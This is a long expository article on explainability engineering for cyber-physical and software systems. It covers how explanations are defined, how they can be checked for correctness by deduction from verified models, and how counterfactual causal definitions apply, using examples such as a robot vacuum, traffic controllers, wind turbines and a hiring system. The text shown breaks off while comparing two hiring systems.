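# Correct and Good Explanations of System Behaviour in Explainability Engineering

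## What an explanation of system behaviour consists of

Explainability engineering is the branch of software and systems engineering concerned with building systems that can explain what they do. It covers robots, vehicles, industrial plant and software with machine-learned components. Researchers ask what an explanation of such a system has to contain, how engineers can check it against the system, and whether it helps the people who receive it.

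A robot vacuum cleaner is a simple example that shows most of the difficulties in explaining system behaviour. *From Explanation Correctness to Explanation Goodness* (Schwammberger, 2024) describes one with a sensor unit for avoiding collisions, a communication unit for the smart home, a behaviour model that determines when the robot must return to its charging station, and a learned component that maps the cleaning area. Suppose the robot skips a room and its owner wants to know why. A defective sensor may have caused it to learn a faulty map, or a cable across the threshold may have blocked its way.

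The *explanandum* is the thing that needs explaining, here the skipped room. Engineers took the term from the philosophy of science. The owner is the *recipient* of the explanation (some authors write "explainee" or "addressee"). Engineers can't design for each owner separately, so they design for a *target group* of recipients with similar knowledge and needs, and picture a representative member of it. Repair technicians are another target group and would want a different explanation of the same skipped room. An explanation also has a *goal*. The owner may only want the room clean tomorrow, while the manufacturer hopes the owner will trust the product.

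Whatever or whoever produces the explanation is usually called the *means*. *Towards a Characterization of Explainable Systems* (Bohlender and Köhl, 2019) allows the means to be a human expert, so a printed manual counts too. A system that contains its own means is *self-explainable*. Whether a system is self-explainable can depend on the target group. *Explainable software systems* (Chazette, Brunotte and Speith, 2022) gives the hypothetical example of a diagnosis program whose findings patients cannot understand until a physician interprets them. The program is self-explainable if it is meant for physicians, but not if it is meant for patients, because they need the physician's interpretation.

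*Context* is the most ambiguous of these terms because it covers two situations. Bersani, Camilli and colleagues (2023), in *A Conceptual Framework for Explainability Requirements in Software-Intensive Systems*, use it to mean the surroundings in which the behaviour occurs. In their example, a hospital robot and a nurse compete for the same medical kit, and the context consists of measurable factors such as the speed and starting position of each and the robot's battery charge. Chazette and colleagues use it to mean the situation in which a person interacts with the system, including the time pressure and the stakes. Leue, Bairy and Schwammberger (2026), in *In Terms of Explainability*, distinguish the two. In their example, Bob tries several times to order a coffee from a smart machine and gives up. Later, his smart home app notifies him that the order failed because the machine had not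 finished cleaning. The failed order and the notice happen at different times and involve different systems. The app is the explaining system and the coffee machine is the explained one. Leue and colleagues speak of self-explainability only when the same system fills both roles.

### Where the field came from

Much of this vocabulary goes back to a five-day seminar in January 2019 at Schloss Dagstuhl, a German meeting centre for computer science. The seminar covered cyber-physical systems, in which software controls physical processes, as in self-driving cars, power grids and factories. It was held because engineers, users, insurers and lawyers were finding the behaviour of such systems increasingly hard to understand, especially where the software learns or adapts itself (Greenyer, Lochau and Vogel, 2019, *Explainable Software for Cyber-Physical Systems (ES4CPS)*). Several disciplines were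 already working on the problem, with few links between them. One working group noticed that participants used the word "explainability" in different senses and drafted a common definition, which its members Bohlender and Köhl later defended at length.

In the same year, *Explainability as a Non-Functional Requirement* (Köhl, Baum and colleagues, 2019) proposed making explainability part of ordinary software development by treating it as a non-functional requirement. Such a requirement concerns a quality of the system, such as security or usability, rather than a task the system performs. Developers would elicit, specify and verify explainability as they do other qualities, and the long-term aim was a standard procedure for certifying it. In 2022 a working group turned the open questions from an interdisciplinary workshop into a research roadmap and used the name explainability engineering.

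### Four definitions and their verbs

By then "explanation" had more than one definition, and others followed. Leue and colleagues compare four, from Köhl and colleagues, Bersani and colleagues, Chazette's 2023 dissertation, and *Explainability Engineering Challenges* by Schwammberger, Mirandola and Wenninghoff (2024). All four define an explanation as information about an explanandum, but they differ in what the information has to achieve and for whom.

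| Definition | What the information does | For whom | Relative to |
|---|---|---|---|
| Köhl and colleagues | makes them understand an aspect of the explanandum | any representative of the target group | a context |
| Bersani and colleagues | makes the explanandum interpretable | the target group | nothing further |
| Chazette's dissertation | contributes to understanding the explanandum | an addressee | a context |
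| Schwammberger and colleagues | makes the explanandum understandable | the target group | a goal |

"Makes understand" is a success condition. If a typical owner reads the message about the skipped room and understands no better than before, the message was not even a poor explanation. Bohlender and Köhl accept this consequence, noting that a spoken message explains nothing to a deaf person. They soften the condition only by referring to representatives, so one driver who cannot read map symbols does not disqualify a map that the average driver reads easily. The condition is demanding for developers, who cannot know that they have built an explainable system until they know that its recipients understand.

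"Interpretable" and "understandable" describe what a group can do with the information, so a message can qualify before anyone reads it. Chazette and colleagues define an explainable system with similar strength, as one in which the explainer "enables" the addressee to understand.

"Contributes to" is a weaker requirement. Suppose the vacuum cleaner's app shows only that the robot could not pass the bedroom door. This counts as a contribution because the owner, who still does not know about the cable, will now look at the doorway and not at the sensor. Leue and colleagues prefer this wording because explaining is usually an exchange, in which information goes back and forth until no more is needed. Their argument is convincing as a description of how people explain things to each other. However, almost any relevant information now qualifies, and a developer cannot tell from the verb alone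 when to stop. Including a goal in the definition, as Leue and colleagues do, presumably helps with this, because one can at least ask whether the recipient has reached the goal or needs more.

The choice of verb also changes what a test with people would have to show. The success condition requires representatives of the group to understand after reading the message, while the weaker condition only requires them to understand more than before.

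None of the four definitions uses the word "true" or a similar term. Bohlender and Köhl address this problem in their commentary by treating information as "factive", which means that information cannot be false, although a representation of it, such as a text or a drawing, can misrepresent. A street map carries information about the streets because a different layout of streets would have produced a different map. They use this idea to distinguish faithful explanations from made-up stories. They also distinguish real understanding from the mere feeling of having understood.

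A true message can still fail this test. An app might display "obstacle in the doorway" whenever the robot misses a room, whatever the cause. When the cable is in the doorway, the message is true, but it gives the owner no information about the cause because the app would have displayed the same words if the sensor had failed.

The other definitions probably do not have this protection, because a false message can be perfectly interpretable. Bersani and colleagues suggest having the nurse rate a sample of explanations from 1 to 5 as one way to measure their quality, but a plausible but false explanation could score well. Leue and colleagues conclude that provable correctness belongs in the definition.

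### The whole system and its learned parts

The best-known research on explanations, explainable artificial intelligence (XAI), develops methods that make learned models transparent, which is narrower than explaining the behaviour of a whole system. Two of the most common methods, LIME and SHAP, estimate how much each input feature contributed to a model's output. Applied to the vacuum cleaner, such a method could show which sensor readings shaped the map, but not, by itself, that a reading came from a broken sensor. It also could not explain why the robot stopped at the cable, because the robot would have stopped there even with a faultless map. For this reason, Schwammberger holds that explanations must be available for the entire system, and that engineers cannot write them all by hand because there are too many components and the learned ones keep changing after the product has left the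 factory.

Researchers disagree about whether a ranking of features is an explanation. Beyer, Wisy and Tomforde (2026), in *Self-Explainability in Self-Adaptive and Self-Organising Systems*, say it is not. In their example, a program highlights the pixels of a medical image that mattered for the diagnosis, but the physician still has to work out how the highlighted region, the disease and the diagnosis are related. Bersani and colleagues propose training a model to predict whether the robot or the nurse will reach the medical kit first, and then applying LIME to the prediction. They do count the result, for instance that the robot's speed does most to reduce the nurse's chances, as an explanation, and a nurse deciding whether to give up the race could use it. But LIME describes the predictor, and whether that description also fits the robot depends on how accurate the predictor is.

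Users need to know about more than a model's reasoning. *Peeking Outside the Black-Box*, by Droste, Deters and colleagues, identifies three other things they need explained: how the system handles personal data, how to operate it, and what its technical terms mean. Its example is a hypothetical image-recognition program for suspicious patches of skin. A dermatologist wants to know why the program arrived at one diagnosis and not another. A lay user may first need to learn how to take a suitable photograph, since a bad one can lead to a wrong diagnosis, and then what the medical words in the result mean. A hypothetical case cannot show how common these needs are, but this one shows that a developer could explain the model completely and still leave a lay user unable to operate the program or understand its result.

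### How far self-explainable systems exist

Few systems explain themselves in practice. Beyer and colleagues searched four digital libraries for work on the subject. They started from 507 publications, as of April 2025, and kept 105 after two rounds of selection. Only 56 of these defined explainability, even implicitly. Beyer and colleagues therefore defined self-explainability as the ability to generate and output explanations of behaviour at runtime. Such an explanation must include the important features behind the behaviour, at least one reason for it, and the steps that shaped it. Of the 105 publications, 24 meet this definition, some only on a generous reading.

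Beyer and colleagues also propose a scale, modelled on the levels of autonomy for vehicles:

- Level 0: the system offers no explanation.
- Level 1: an explanation exists and someone can retrieve it while the system runs.
- Level 2: the system recognises behaviour that needs explaining and supplies the explanation unprompted.
- Level 3: it tailors explanations to different target groups.
- Level 4: it adapts them to individual needs or elaborates on request.
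- Level 5: it can explain all its behaviour, past, future and hypothetical, to every relevant group.

No system built so far goes beyond Level 2. Five of the 24 publications describe systems that reach Level 2, eight describe systems that stop at Level 1, and the other eleven describe concepts that have not been built, so their levels are goals. One of the five, an architecture for smart homes, comes close to what the owner of the vacuum cleaner would want. Small explanatory components, each attached to one part of the house, send their findings to a central unit, which combines them into a text for the resident. The architecture has been demonstrated as a proof of concept.

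The count may miss similar systems described in other terms, because the search favoured work that uses words such as "self-explaining". It also excludes everything after April 2025. Only one of the 24 falls into the survey's category for language models, which have changed a great deal since then. Even so, there is a clear gap between the definitions and practice. Three of the four definitions above tie an explanation to a target group, and the fourth ties it to an addressee, but tailoring begins only at Level 3, where there are no finished systems.

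### Being right and being helpful

A message about the skipped bedroom can be right about the robot, and it can help the owner who reads it. Schwammberger calls these properties correctness and goodness, and counts an explanation as good only if it rests on a correct one. An engineer can check correctness by comparing the message with the robot, without involving owners, but only owners can show whether the message helps them.

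An explanation can be correct without being useful to the person who receives it. In the running example from the Dagstuhl seminar, a navigation system directs a driver off the freeway and back on at the next opportunity, for no visible reason. The system had received a traffic message about an accident on the stretch in between. Its complete message log accurately records that reason, and Greenyer and colleagues report the working group's view that the log would be a perfect explanation for an engineer. The average driver could not understand the log, but a symbol on the map at the accident site might have been enough.

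An explanation can also be wrong and still help. Suppose the vacuum cleaner's app reports that a cable on the threshold is stopping the robot, when the obstacle is the threshold's raised edge. The owner still learns where the robot gets stuck, lifts it across, and gets a clean bedroom. Another owner who reads the same message moves the cable and goes out, but the robot still can't cross the threshold, so the bedroom stays dusty.

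## Correctness as deduction from verified system models

Looking at the threshold would show that the app is wrong about the cable, but a manufacturer can't inspect every customer's home. Schwammberger proposes comparing explanations with the models that engineers used to design the robot. Under the 2024 definition, an internal explanation *E* of an explanandum *X* is correct if one can deduce it from provably correct system models *Sys* and environment descriptions *Env*.

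*Sys* stands for the technical descriptions that engineers produce during development, such as architecture diagrams, communication protocols and automata. An automaton lists the states a system can be in and the conditions under which it moves from one to another. The vacuum cleaner's *Sys* would include the rule that sends it back to its charging station. *Env* describes the system's surroundings, and Schwammberger also includes models of human behaviour in it. Deducing *E* means reaching it from these descriptions by logical steps that a program can check. The definition leaves out recorded data from the robot, which an explanation of a single event also needs, because no design model contains the fact that something blocked the bedroom door this morning.

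"Provably correct" means only that a model has been proved to have some stated property. Schwammberger and Klös (2022), in *From Specification Models to Explanation Models*, work with a simplified version of a controller for self-driving cars at crossings. Earlier research had proved the original controller safe. The proof shows that cars do not collide if they behave as the controller prescribes, but not that any real car behaves that way. Schwammberger and Klös therefore also assume that the model contains every possible behaviour of the system and represents this behaviour accurately. An incomplete model can still explain the behaviour it contains, but an inaccurate one will probably produce false explanations. Engineers may be able to trace a false explanation back to the error in the model.

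The explanation is "internal" because it first exists in a machine-readable form, such as a logical expression, and later becomes a sentence or a picture. A sentence like "The robot stopped because of the cable" could mean that the robot ran into the cable, that a sensor detected it, or that a rule forbids crossing it. A logical expression has one meaning, so engineers can apply existing verification techniques to it, and the system can process its own explanations. However, the definition covers only the internal form, so a correct expression can still become a misleading sentence.

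### The MAB-EX loop

Internal explanations are part of MAB-EX (monitor, analyse, build, explain), a framework that Blumreiter, Greenyer and colleagues (2019) proposed in *Towards Self-Explainable Cyber-Physical Systems*. They adapted it from an IBM design for systems that adjust themselves while running, in which a program monitors the system, analyses the data, plans a change and executes it. MAB-EX keeps the first two steps, but then builds and delivers an explanation.

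In their example, roadworks block one lane of a road. Approaching cars register with a controller, which lets them pass or makes them stop. One driver has to stop although the roadworks are in the opposite lane and the road ahead looks free. In the monitoring phase, the explaining program records the car's lane and the controller's reply. In the analysis phase, it determines whether the situation calls for an explanation. Here, it does whenever the controller refuses entry to a car in that lane. In other systems, the trigger might be a question from the user or a change from earlier behaviour. In the build phase, the program finds that the driver has to stop because a car is coming the other way and an emergency vehicle has also registered. In the last phase, it puts the result into a form that suits the driver.

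The build phase depends on an *explanation model*, a structure that links the system's actions to their possible reasons. Blumreiter and colleagues sketch two kinds. One is a tree that an expert draws by hand. Its root is the event "vehicle stops", and each node below it holds a possible reason, a condition the program can check against the system's data, and a sentence for the driver. Researchers had already used such trees to explain the behaviour of autonomous underwater vehicles to their operators. A hand-drawn tree requires little or no change to the system, but it covers only the events its designer foresaw. It also has no formal connection to the controller, so it would not meet Schwammberger's definition unless someone separately proved that the tree and the controller agree.

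The other kind consists of executable scenarios, short programs that specify how the controller must react to each event, with a comment giving the reason. Running them can also answer questions about the future, such as when the car will be able to pass. Engineers can even use the scenarios as the controller's final code. The explanations would then come from the same rules that stopped the car, although a person still has to write the comments.

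### Extracting an explanation model

Schwammberger and Klös derive the tree from a model that engineers have already built and verified, rather than drawing it by hand. Here the model is the crossing controller, a timed automaton whose conditions can refer to clocks as well as data. A car approaching a crossing broadcasts its priority, which rises the longer the car waits, and compares it with the priorities of the other cars. If another car has at least the same priority, or their paths would collide, the car returns to its initial state. Otherwise it prepares to turn after a fixed waiting time. From then on it aborts only if a vehicle such as an ambulance appears with a priority that is higher by at least a margin *s*.

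The extraction method works backwards through this automaton, linking each action to the conditions on the transition that triggers it and any conditions on the state the car is leaving. For example, the car broadcasts its priority because there is a crossing ahead. Together, these links form a first explanation model, which Schwammberger and Klös call EM1. Four further steps adapt this model to its users.

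| Model | What the step does | Result for a passenger at the crossing |
|---|---|---|
| EM1 | links every action to its possible reasons | includes broadcasting, preparing, starting, aborting, finishing and two internal counters |
| EM2 | hides branches that do not matter for the purpose | drops the counters |
| EM3 | hides branches that do not matter to this type of recipient | keeps only starting and aborting |
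| EM4 | adds information that the system model lacks | labels a clock condition "manoeuvre time exceeded" and the margin *s* as an emergency vehicle's right of way |
| EM5 | adapts the model to one person while the system runs | starts as a copy of EM4 |

The steps to EM2 and EM3 only remove whole branches, so whatever remains is as correct as it was in EM1. The step to EM4 is riskier because *s* is just a number in the automaton, which doesn't mention ambulances. The label "emergency" therefore can't be deduced without the definition's *Env*. An expert has to supply the meaning of *s*, or a program has to take it from formalised traffic rules. Ordinary cars also gain priority by waiting, so an engineer would have to show that none of them can ever exceed the margin before the label counts as proved.

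Once the model is in use, EM5 can change because a passenger asks for more detail or switches off an explanation that has become tiresome, or because a software update alters the system's behaviour. After an update, engineers would have to run the whole extraction again unless they find a way to replace only the affected branches.

A real product has several models, and each yields its own tree. *Explaining Cyber-Physical System Behavior with Digital Twins* (Michael, Schwammberger and Wortmann, 2024) combines the trees from three kinds of model for a digital twin, a software counterpart that receives data from a physical machine and sends commands back to it. These are a technical description of the machine, models of the processes it takes part in, and the rules by which the twin chooses its actions. The trees may overlap if, for instance, the description and a process model both contain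 the rule that a car must stop when its battery overheats. A program would find such duplicates by checking for bisimulation, a relation that holds when two structures allow the same steps at every point, and would then delete one copy and merge the trees. The method works for models with discrete steps. Deriving explanations from continuous equations or learned models remains an open research question.

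### From tree to sentence

Schwammberger illustrates the resulting explanation model with a vacuum cleaner. At the top of the model are actions A, B and C, which include "emergency brake" and "drive to station". Below them are possible reasons, such as "out of energy", "obstacle in the way" and "sensor obscured". One branch from action C, the emergency brake, leads to two reasons joined by "and": an obstacle in the way (x2) and an obscured sensor (y2).

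Suppose the robot brakes sharply in the hallway. Monitoring detects the braking, and the analysis finds that the owner might want a reason. The program then looks up C in the tree, follows the branch down to x2 and y2, and confirms from the recorded data that both conditions held. This path is the internal explanation: because(C, and(x2, y2)). In the last phase, the program replaces the symbols with words and tells the owner that the robot braked because something was in its way and a sensor was obscured.

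To check this explanation, an engineer would verify that the behaviour model contains a transition on which x2 and y2 together lead to C, and that the robot took this transition. This is routine, but the word "because" is harder to check, since ordinary logic has no rule for deducing a "because" from a model. Schwammberger does not supply such a rule and leaves the full formalisation to other work. In the extraction method, "because" means only that the conditions come before the action in the automaton.

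### How much of this is automatic

Most of the pipeline has not been built. Schwammberger and Klös did not implement their process, although they expect every step except the expert's annotation to work without human help. Two years later, Schwammberger still described the framework as "only conceptual", with one worked example each for a driving controller and digital twins. MASE, Schwammberger's research group in Karlsruhe, says on its website that it is still developing methods for automatic extraction.

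According to *Validation of the MAB-EX Framework through Requirements Analysis and a Case Study* (Leue, 2025), MAB-EX is also still coarse. Leue collected 77 requirements for the architecture of such systems from the literature and derived another 21 from the needs of people who deal with a traffic management system. The requirements MAB-EX explicitly includes so far do not cover all the users' needs.

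Related research has automated more. *Counterfactual Causality in Real-Time Systems* presents a program that computes causes in timed automata modelled in the verification tool Uppaal. The program helps engineers understand why a model violates a requirement, so it could presumably automate part of the build phase. However, it may be unable to handle large models because the problem is EXPSPACE-complete, so the memory required grows exponentially with input size in the worst case.

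### Explanations that depend on what the recipient lacks

Schwammberger's definition of correctness does not mention the recipient, who comes in only when a designer tailors the model. Fey, Fränzle and Drechsler (2022), in *Self-Explanation in Systems of Systems*, make the recipient part of the deduction. Dominik and Drechsler (2026), in *Behavior-Driven Explainability*, set out their pattern, which has three parts: a model M of how the system behaves, a belief B about the current situation, and a target T, the event that needs explaining. The recipient A, who may be a person or another machine, has a model M_A and a belief B_A from which T does not follow. The explaining system has its own model and belief, and uses them to find information X such that

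M_A, B_A + X ⊨ T.

The symbol ⊨ means "entails". X is an explanation if the recipient's own model and beliefs, together with X, entail the event.

Suppose the vacuum cleaner has stopped because of a sock in the hallway. A visitor who knows that the robot stops for obstacles, but has no belief about whether the hallway is clear, only needs to learn about the sock. The owner's daughter, who dropped the sock and knows how the robot works, needs no explanation. The owner is certain that the hallway is clear, so adding X to the owner's beliefs would make them contradictory. In classical logic, contradictory premises entail everything, so T would follow, but so would any other statement. The pattern therefore has a second operation, ⊕, by which X overwrites the belief it contradicts. Dominik and Drechsler call the result a counterfactual explanation because the recipient had assumed a different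 situation.

This gives "explanation" a precise meaning that varies with the recipient, and it shows why a complete log can be useless. But the formula adds X to the recipient's beliefs about the situation, not to their model. If someone does not know that the robot stops for obstacles, telling them about a sock will not help. The pattern works for such a person only if general rules can also count as beliefs.

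The formula also does not require X to be true. Anyone who knows that cables stop the robot could deduce the stop from "There is a cable on the threshold", even when there is no cable. The recipient is protected only by the explaining system's own model and belief, which X comes from and which may be wrong. A cautious designer could combine the two approaches by accepting X only if it follows from verified models and also closes the gap in the recipient's knowledge. Fey and colleagues worked out their pattern for Mealy machines, automata whose output depends on the current state and input. They did not test it in experiments, as Akbari and Drechsler (2026) point out in their review *On the Origins of Self-Explainability in Cyber-Physical Systems*.

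### Explanations from scenarios

Dominik and Drechsler apply the pattern to behaviour-driven development scenarios, which many software teams already write. A team uses these short scenarios to describe the desired behaviour before it writes any code. Each scenario has a "Given" part for the starting situation, a "When" part for what happens, and a "Then" part for the result. Existing tools can run the scenarios as tests.

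Behavior-Driven Explainability treats each scenario as an implication, with the Given and When steps as the condition and the Then steps as the consequence. It explains an event by selecting the scenarios whose Then steps include that event, keeping those whose Given and When steps overlap most with what the question mentions, and rewording their conditions as a reason. The explanation is local if the question mentions a particular run of the system and global otherwise.

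Their case study concerns a simulated processor based on RISC-V, an open standard for processor instructions. The processor raises an error when a program tries to store a 32-bit word at an address not divisible by four, or a 16-bit half-word at an address not divisible by two. Each of three scenarios describes the error for a different store instruction. A developer who asks when the error occurs gets an answer that combines all three scenarios.

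Another question is why a small function that multiplies two numbers and stores the product at an address *m* works when *m* is 0, 12 or 24 but fails when *m* is 34. Only the scenario for storing a whole word matches the instruction in this function. The explanation is therefore that 34 leaves a remainder of 2 when divided by 4. Dominik and Drechsler also contrast 34 with 24, which leaves no remainder, and advise allowing only multiples of 4.

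The developer can check each of these answers against a particular scenario, which is an advantage over searching a long specification. But Dominik and Drechsler report no tool that produces the answers, and three scenarios about one error give little evidence of how the method would handle thousands. The source is also weaker than the one in Schwammberger's definition, because passing a scenario's tests shows that the processor behaves as described only for the values tested, while a proof would cover all values.

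### Deducible but irrelevant

Philosophers have long debated whether deducing an event is enough to explain it. In 1948 Carl Hempel and Paul Oppenheim argued that one explains an event by deducing it from general laws and particular facts. In an example usually attributed to Sylvain Bromberger, one deduces the length of a flagpole's shadow from the height of the pole, the angle of the sun and the laws of optics, and this does seem to explain the shadow. But one can also deduce the height of the pole from the length of the shadow, and hardly anyone would say that the shadow explains the height. In Henry Kyburg's example, a magician casts a spell on table salt, which then dissolves in water. Since all salt under a spell dissolves in water, one can validly deduce that this salt will dissolve, but the spell is irrelevant to why it does.

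System models allow both mistakes. A car with the crossing controller starts its turn only if it has detected no collision on its path. If the car started its turn, we can deduce that it had detected no collision, but the turn does not explain why the path was free. The extraction method avoids this mistake because it always explains an action by the conditions before it. The definition of correctness mentions only deduction, so it would accept the turn as an explanation of the free path.

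An explanation of the vacuum cleaner's behaviour could include an irrelevant premise, as in the salt example. Suppose the vacuum cleaner brakes for every obstacle, whether or not a sensor is obscured. Braking then follows from the obstacle alone, but also from the obstacle and the obscured sensor together, because an extra premise never invalidates a deduction. Extraction would not necessarily remove the extra premise. An engineer might have modelled braking as two transitions, one for an obscured sensor and one for a clear one, and the tree would copy the sensor condition from the model. The owner would then clean the sensor even though it had nothing to do with the braking.

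Schwammberger and Klös offer a partial answer. They count information as relevant if it brings the recipient's picture of the world closer to the actual one, and they hide branches that do not serve the purpose or the recipient. But they hide only entire branches, so an unnecessary condition inside a useful branch remains.

A better remedy for the needless condition is to find a minimal reason by removing each condition in turn and testing whether the action still follows. *Sufficient Reasons and Explanations for Reactive Systems* (2026) defines minimal sufficient reasons for systems that continuously respond to inputs, and gives algorithms for checking and computing them. Its prototype is not yet fully automatic. *Explaining Failures of Cyber-Physical Systems with Actual Causality* (2026) computes sufficient explanations for failures, with one algorithm that favours accuracy and another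 that favours speed. Minimality does not help with the flagpole, however, because deducing its height requires both the shadow and the angle of the sun, so neither can be removed. To exclude both mistakes, a definition must include a condition about causes, for instance one based on what would have happened otherwise.

### When the machine departs from its model

Even a relevant deduction only concerns the model. Michael and colleagues note that the behaviour of machines drifts away from their designers' assumptions over time, as when an ageing car uses more fuel for the same distance. The vacuum cleaner's bumper might wear out and start to register collisions in an empty hallway. The recorded data would then contain "obstacle in the way", and the explanation would follow validly from that entry and the model's braking rule, even though there was no obstacle. Strictly, one can deduce only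 that the bumper reported an obstacle.

According to Akbari and Drechsler, explanations from design models can be highly faithful to the model and easy to trace to requirements, but their typical weakness is that they become unreliable when the system enters situations the model does not cover.

Behavior-Driven Explainability has the same difficulty. A faulty processor might raise the address error for address 24, which is valid. The selection step looks for the scenario that overlaps most with the run, even if some of its conditions don't hold, so it would again pick the one for storing a whole word. The developer would notice the fault only after checking 24 against the scenario's condition and finding that it is divisible by four. Dominik and Drechsler acknowledge that local explanations work only if the implementation stays close to the specification.

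*Automated Self-Explanation of Expected versus Perceived Behavior for Interacting Digital Systems* (Alkhiyami, Martino and Fey, 2026) presents an algorithm for explaining mismatches between expected and perceived behavior. In its main example, a wind park orders a turbine to operate normally, but the turbine starts to adjust its blades. The park's model of the turbine has only three states: shutdown, reduced speed and normal operation. The turbine's own model also has internal states, such as blade adjustment. The algorithm takes the models and a list of assumptions as input. Some assumptions concern the park's orders and how the turbine should respond to them. Others belong to the turbine, for example that the wind exceeds a threshold and that the turbine must adjust its blades in such wind.

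The program turns the models and assumptions into one formula covering a limited number of steps. A solver then checks whether everything in the formula can be true at once. If it can't, the program removes the turbine's conflicting assumptions one by one, in an order determined by weights that an engineer can set, until the contradiction disappears. The removed assumptions are the explanation. Here the program removed the assumption about the wind speed, so the turbine can report that the wind was too strong.

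Removing the rule about adjusting the blades would also have resolved the contradiction, and the explanation would then have concerned the turbine's design instead of the weather. Alkhiyami and colleagues recognise that a mismatch can have several minimal explanations, and their program picks one by its weights. A park operator who has never heard of the rule might need the explanation about the design more.

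The program took 0.2 seconds for the smallest turbine model and 72 seconds for the largest, which had 31 states. In a second example, with a traffic controller and self-driving vehicles, it took 0.6 seconds for ten vehicles. Alkhiyami and colleagues consider the method too slow to generate explanations in real time and plan to compute likely ones in advance. Unlike the extraction pipeline, the method exists as working code, which they have published.

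However, the algorithm compares the park's model of the turbine with the turbine's model of itself. Suppose a bearing seizes in a light breeze and the turbine stops. Both models allow a turbine to operate normally in a light breeze, so the solver would find no contradiction and the program would return an empty explanation. To detect the mismatch between model and turbine, someone has to check the model against the physical turbine.

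MAB-EX partly addresses this by monitoring the real system. If a car performs an emergency manoeuvre in freak weather and the explanation model does not include such behaviour, the build phase fails, which indicates that the model needs an update. Experts or a learning program can then add the missing behaviour so that it can be explained next time. Michael and colleagues also suggest reconstructing the machine's actual processes from its data and comparing them with the planned ones. These measures should work well for behaviour that is missing from the model. The worn bumper is a harder case because the model does contain a reason for the braking, and nothing prompts anyone to doubt it.

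### Idealised surroundings

A manufacturer can keep a robot close to its model by testing and repairing it, but has no such control over people's homes. Leue and colleagues adopt Schwammberger's definition as one of their requirements for explainable systems: an explanation must be deducible from provably correct models of the system and its context. They consider this achievable for the system, because engineers build it from models. They concede that complete correctness is a problem for the context, because models of it are always idealised. For example, a model of homes might list only furniture, cables and rugs as obstacles. If a sleeping cat blocks the robot, the best explanation deducible from that model would wrongly name a rug as the obstacle.

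The concession matters more for Leue and colleagues than for Schwammberger, because they also make provable correctness part of their definition of an explanation. Under a strict reading of that definition, a message that relies on an idealised description of the home would not count as an explanation. This reading would exclude most of what an owner wants to know, including why the robot skipped the bedroom.

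It seems more workable to call an explanation correct relative to stated assumptions. The scenario language that Blumreiter and colleagues use already separates guarantees about the software from assumptions about its surroundings. An engineer could prove that the robot brakes whenever its bumper reports contact, and list as an assumption that the bumper reports contact only when something is there. This is a weaker kind of correctness than Schwammberger's, but a technician can use the listed assumptions to decide what to inspect when an explanation looks wrong.

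Sometimes the recipient can check the assumptions directly. In an example from Leue and colleagues, the driver of an emergency vehicle asks a traffic management system for the safest way through a crossing that is hard to see from a distance. The system sends a route and live images of the crossing, so the driver can see whether the road is clear.

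## Verifying that those affected can know why something happened

The driver at the crossing can check the road only because the system sends the images. People can work out why a system did something only if they can observe enough of what it does, and a system may contain a correct explanation that nobody outside it ever sees. In *Explainability Requirements as Hyperproperties*, Finkbeiner and Siber (2025) propose verifying in advance that the affected person will always be able to know an explanation, whereas other researchers check whether a given explanation is right.

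### Causes the recipient did not already know

Their method needs a theory of causes, which deduction alone does not provide. Lewis (1973), in *Causation*, starts from the idea that a cause makes a difference to what happens. To say what would have happened otherwise, Lewis ranks possible worlds by how closely they resemble the actual world. "If A were true, C would be true" holds if some world with both A and C is closer to the actual world than any world with A but without C, or, trivially, if A is impossible. One actual event depends causally on another if the first would not have occurred without the second.

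This makes the shadow depend on the flagpole, and not the reverse. Had the pole been shorter, the shadow would have been shorter. Lewis excludes "backtracking" claims, such as that a shorter shadow would have meant a shorter pole. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Counterfactual Theories of Causation* (2001) explains that we normally hold the past fixed up to about the moment of the imagined change. The pole was there before its shadow, so its height stays the same when we imagine a shorter shadow.

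Halpern and Pearl (2008), in *Causes and Explanations*, use equations in place of worlds. Each equation describes one mechanism, for instance how the height of the pole and the angle of the sun determine the length of the shadow. To test for a cause, one sets a variable to a different value by hand and recalculates whatever depends on it. Their definition of an explanation also includes the recipient's knowledge, in the form of a set of situations that the recipient considers possible. A fact explains an event for this recipient under four conditions:

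1. The event occurs in every situation the recipient considers possible, so the recipient takes it as established.
2. In each of these situations in which the fact is true, it is a sufficient cause of the event.
3. No part of the fact would meet the second condition without the rest.
4. The recipient considers it possible that the fact is true and also possible that it is false, so learning it would be news.

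The third condition excludes irrelevant facts, such as the vacuum cleaner's obscured sensor, because the obstacle alone is enough to make the robot brake. This holds even if the model has a separate transition for each sensor state.

Under the fourth definition, what counts as an explanation depends on who receives it. Halpern and Pearl borrow an example from the philosopher Peter Gärdenfors, in which a Mr. Johansson has lung cancer after years of work in asbestos manufacturing. Someone who knows what asbestos does to lungs, but not where Johansson worked, needs to hear about the job, while a colleague from the factory needs to hear about the asbestos fibres. This definition requires a cause, whereas Fey and colleagues' pattern requires only a logical consequence. Neither requires the explanation to be true, although Halpern and Pearl note that this requirement is easy to add to their definition.

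### The requirement as a formula

Finkbeiner and Siber apply Lewis's counterfactuals to the executions of a system, that is, to complete step-by-step histories of what happens in it. The executions that the system model allows take the place of possible worlds. Three operators do most of the work:

- □φ, "always φ": φ holds now and at every later step.
- K<sub>a</sub> φ, "agent *a* knows φ": φ holds at this step in every execution that *a* cannot tell apart from the actual one, given everything *a* has observed so far.
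- φ ◇→<sub>a</sub> ψ, "had φ been so, ψ might have been so": of the executions with φ that are closest to the actual one, at least one also has ψ.

The agent can be a person or a program. The counterfactual has the subscript *a* because agents may differ in what they count as close.

In the main example, an applicant *a* hopes for a job offer. *Internal Counterfactual Explainability* (ICE) is the requirement

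□ ( ¬offer → ⋁<sub>α,β ∈ Att(a)</sub> K<sub>a</sub> ( (α ∧ β) ◇→<sub>a</sub> offer ) ).

The box makes the requirement apply at every step. "¬offer →" limits it to steps where the applicant has no offer. The large ⋁ is an "or" over pairs of attributes, α and β, that the applicant could have applied with. For at least one pair, the applicant must know that applying with those attributes might have led to an offer. Finkbeiner and Siber call the requirement internal because it considers only the applicant's own attributes.

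Because the "or" stands outside the K, the same pair must work in every execution that the applicant cannot rule out. It is not enough for each of these executions to have a successful pair if the pairs differ.

"Might" is also weaker than "would". If several executions are equally close, "might" requires an offer in at least one of them. This makes no difference in the hiring example, because there is only one relevant closest execution.

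### Two hiring systems

In each round, a recruiter chooses a preferred job (accounting, sales or IT) and a preferred gender, while an applicant of some gender applies for one of the jobs. If the job and gender both match the recruiter's preferences, the applicant gets an offer. The rounds go on forever, so "the applicant" represents a series of people.

Finkbeiner and Siber compare two versions of this system with identical states, transitions and offers. In one, the applicant sees the recruiter's preference after applying. In the other, the applicant sees only the application and whether there is an offer. Seeing the preference does not help anyone get the job in that round, because both sides choose at the same time.

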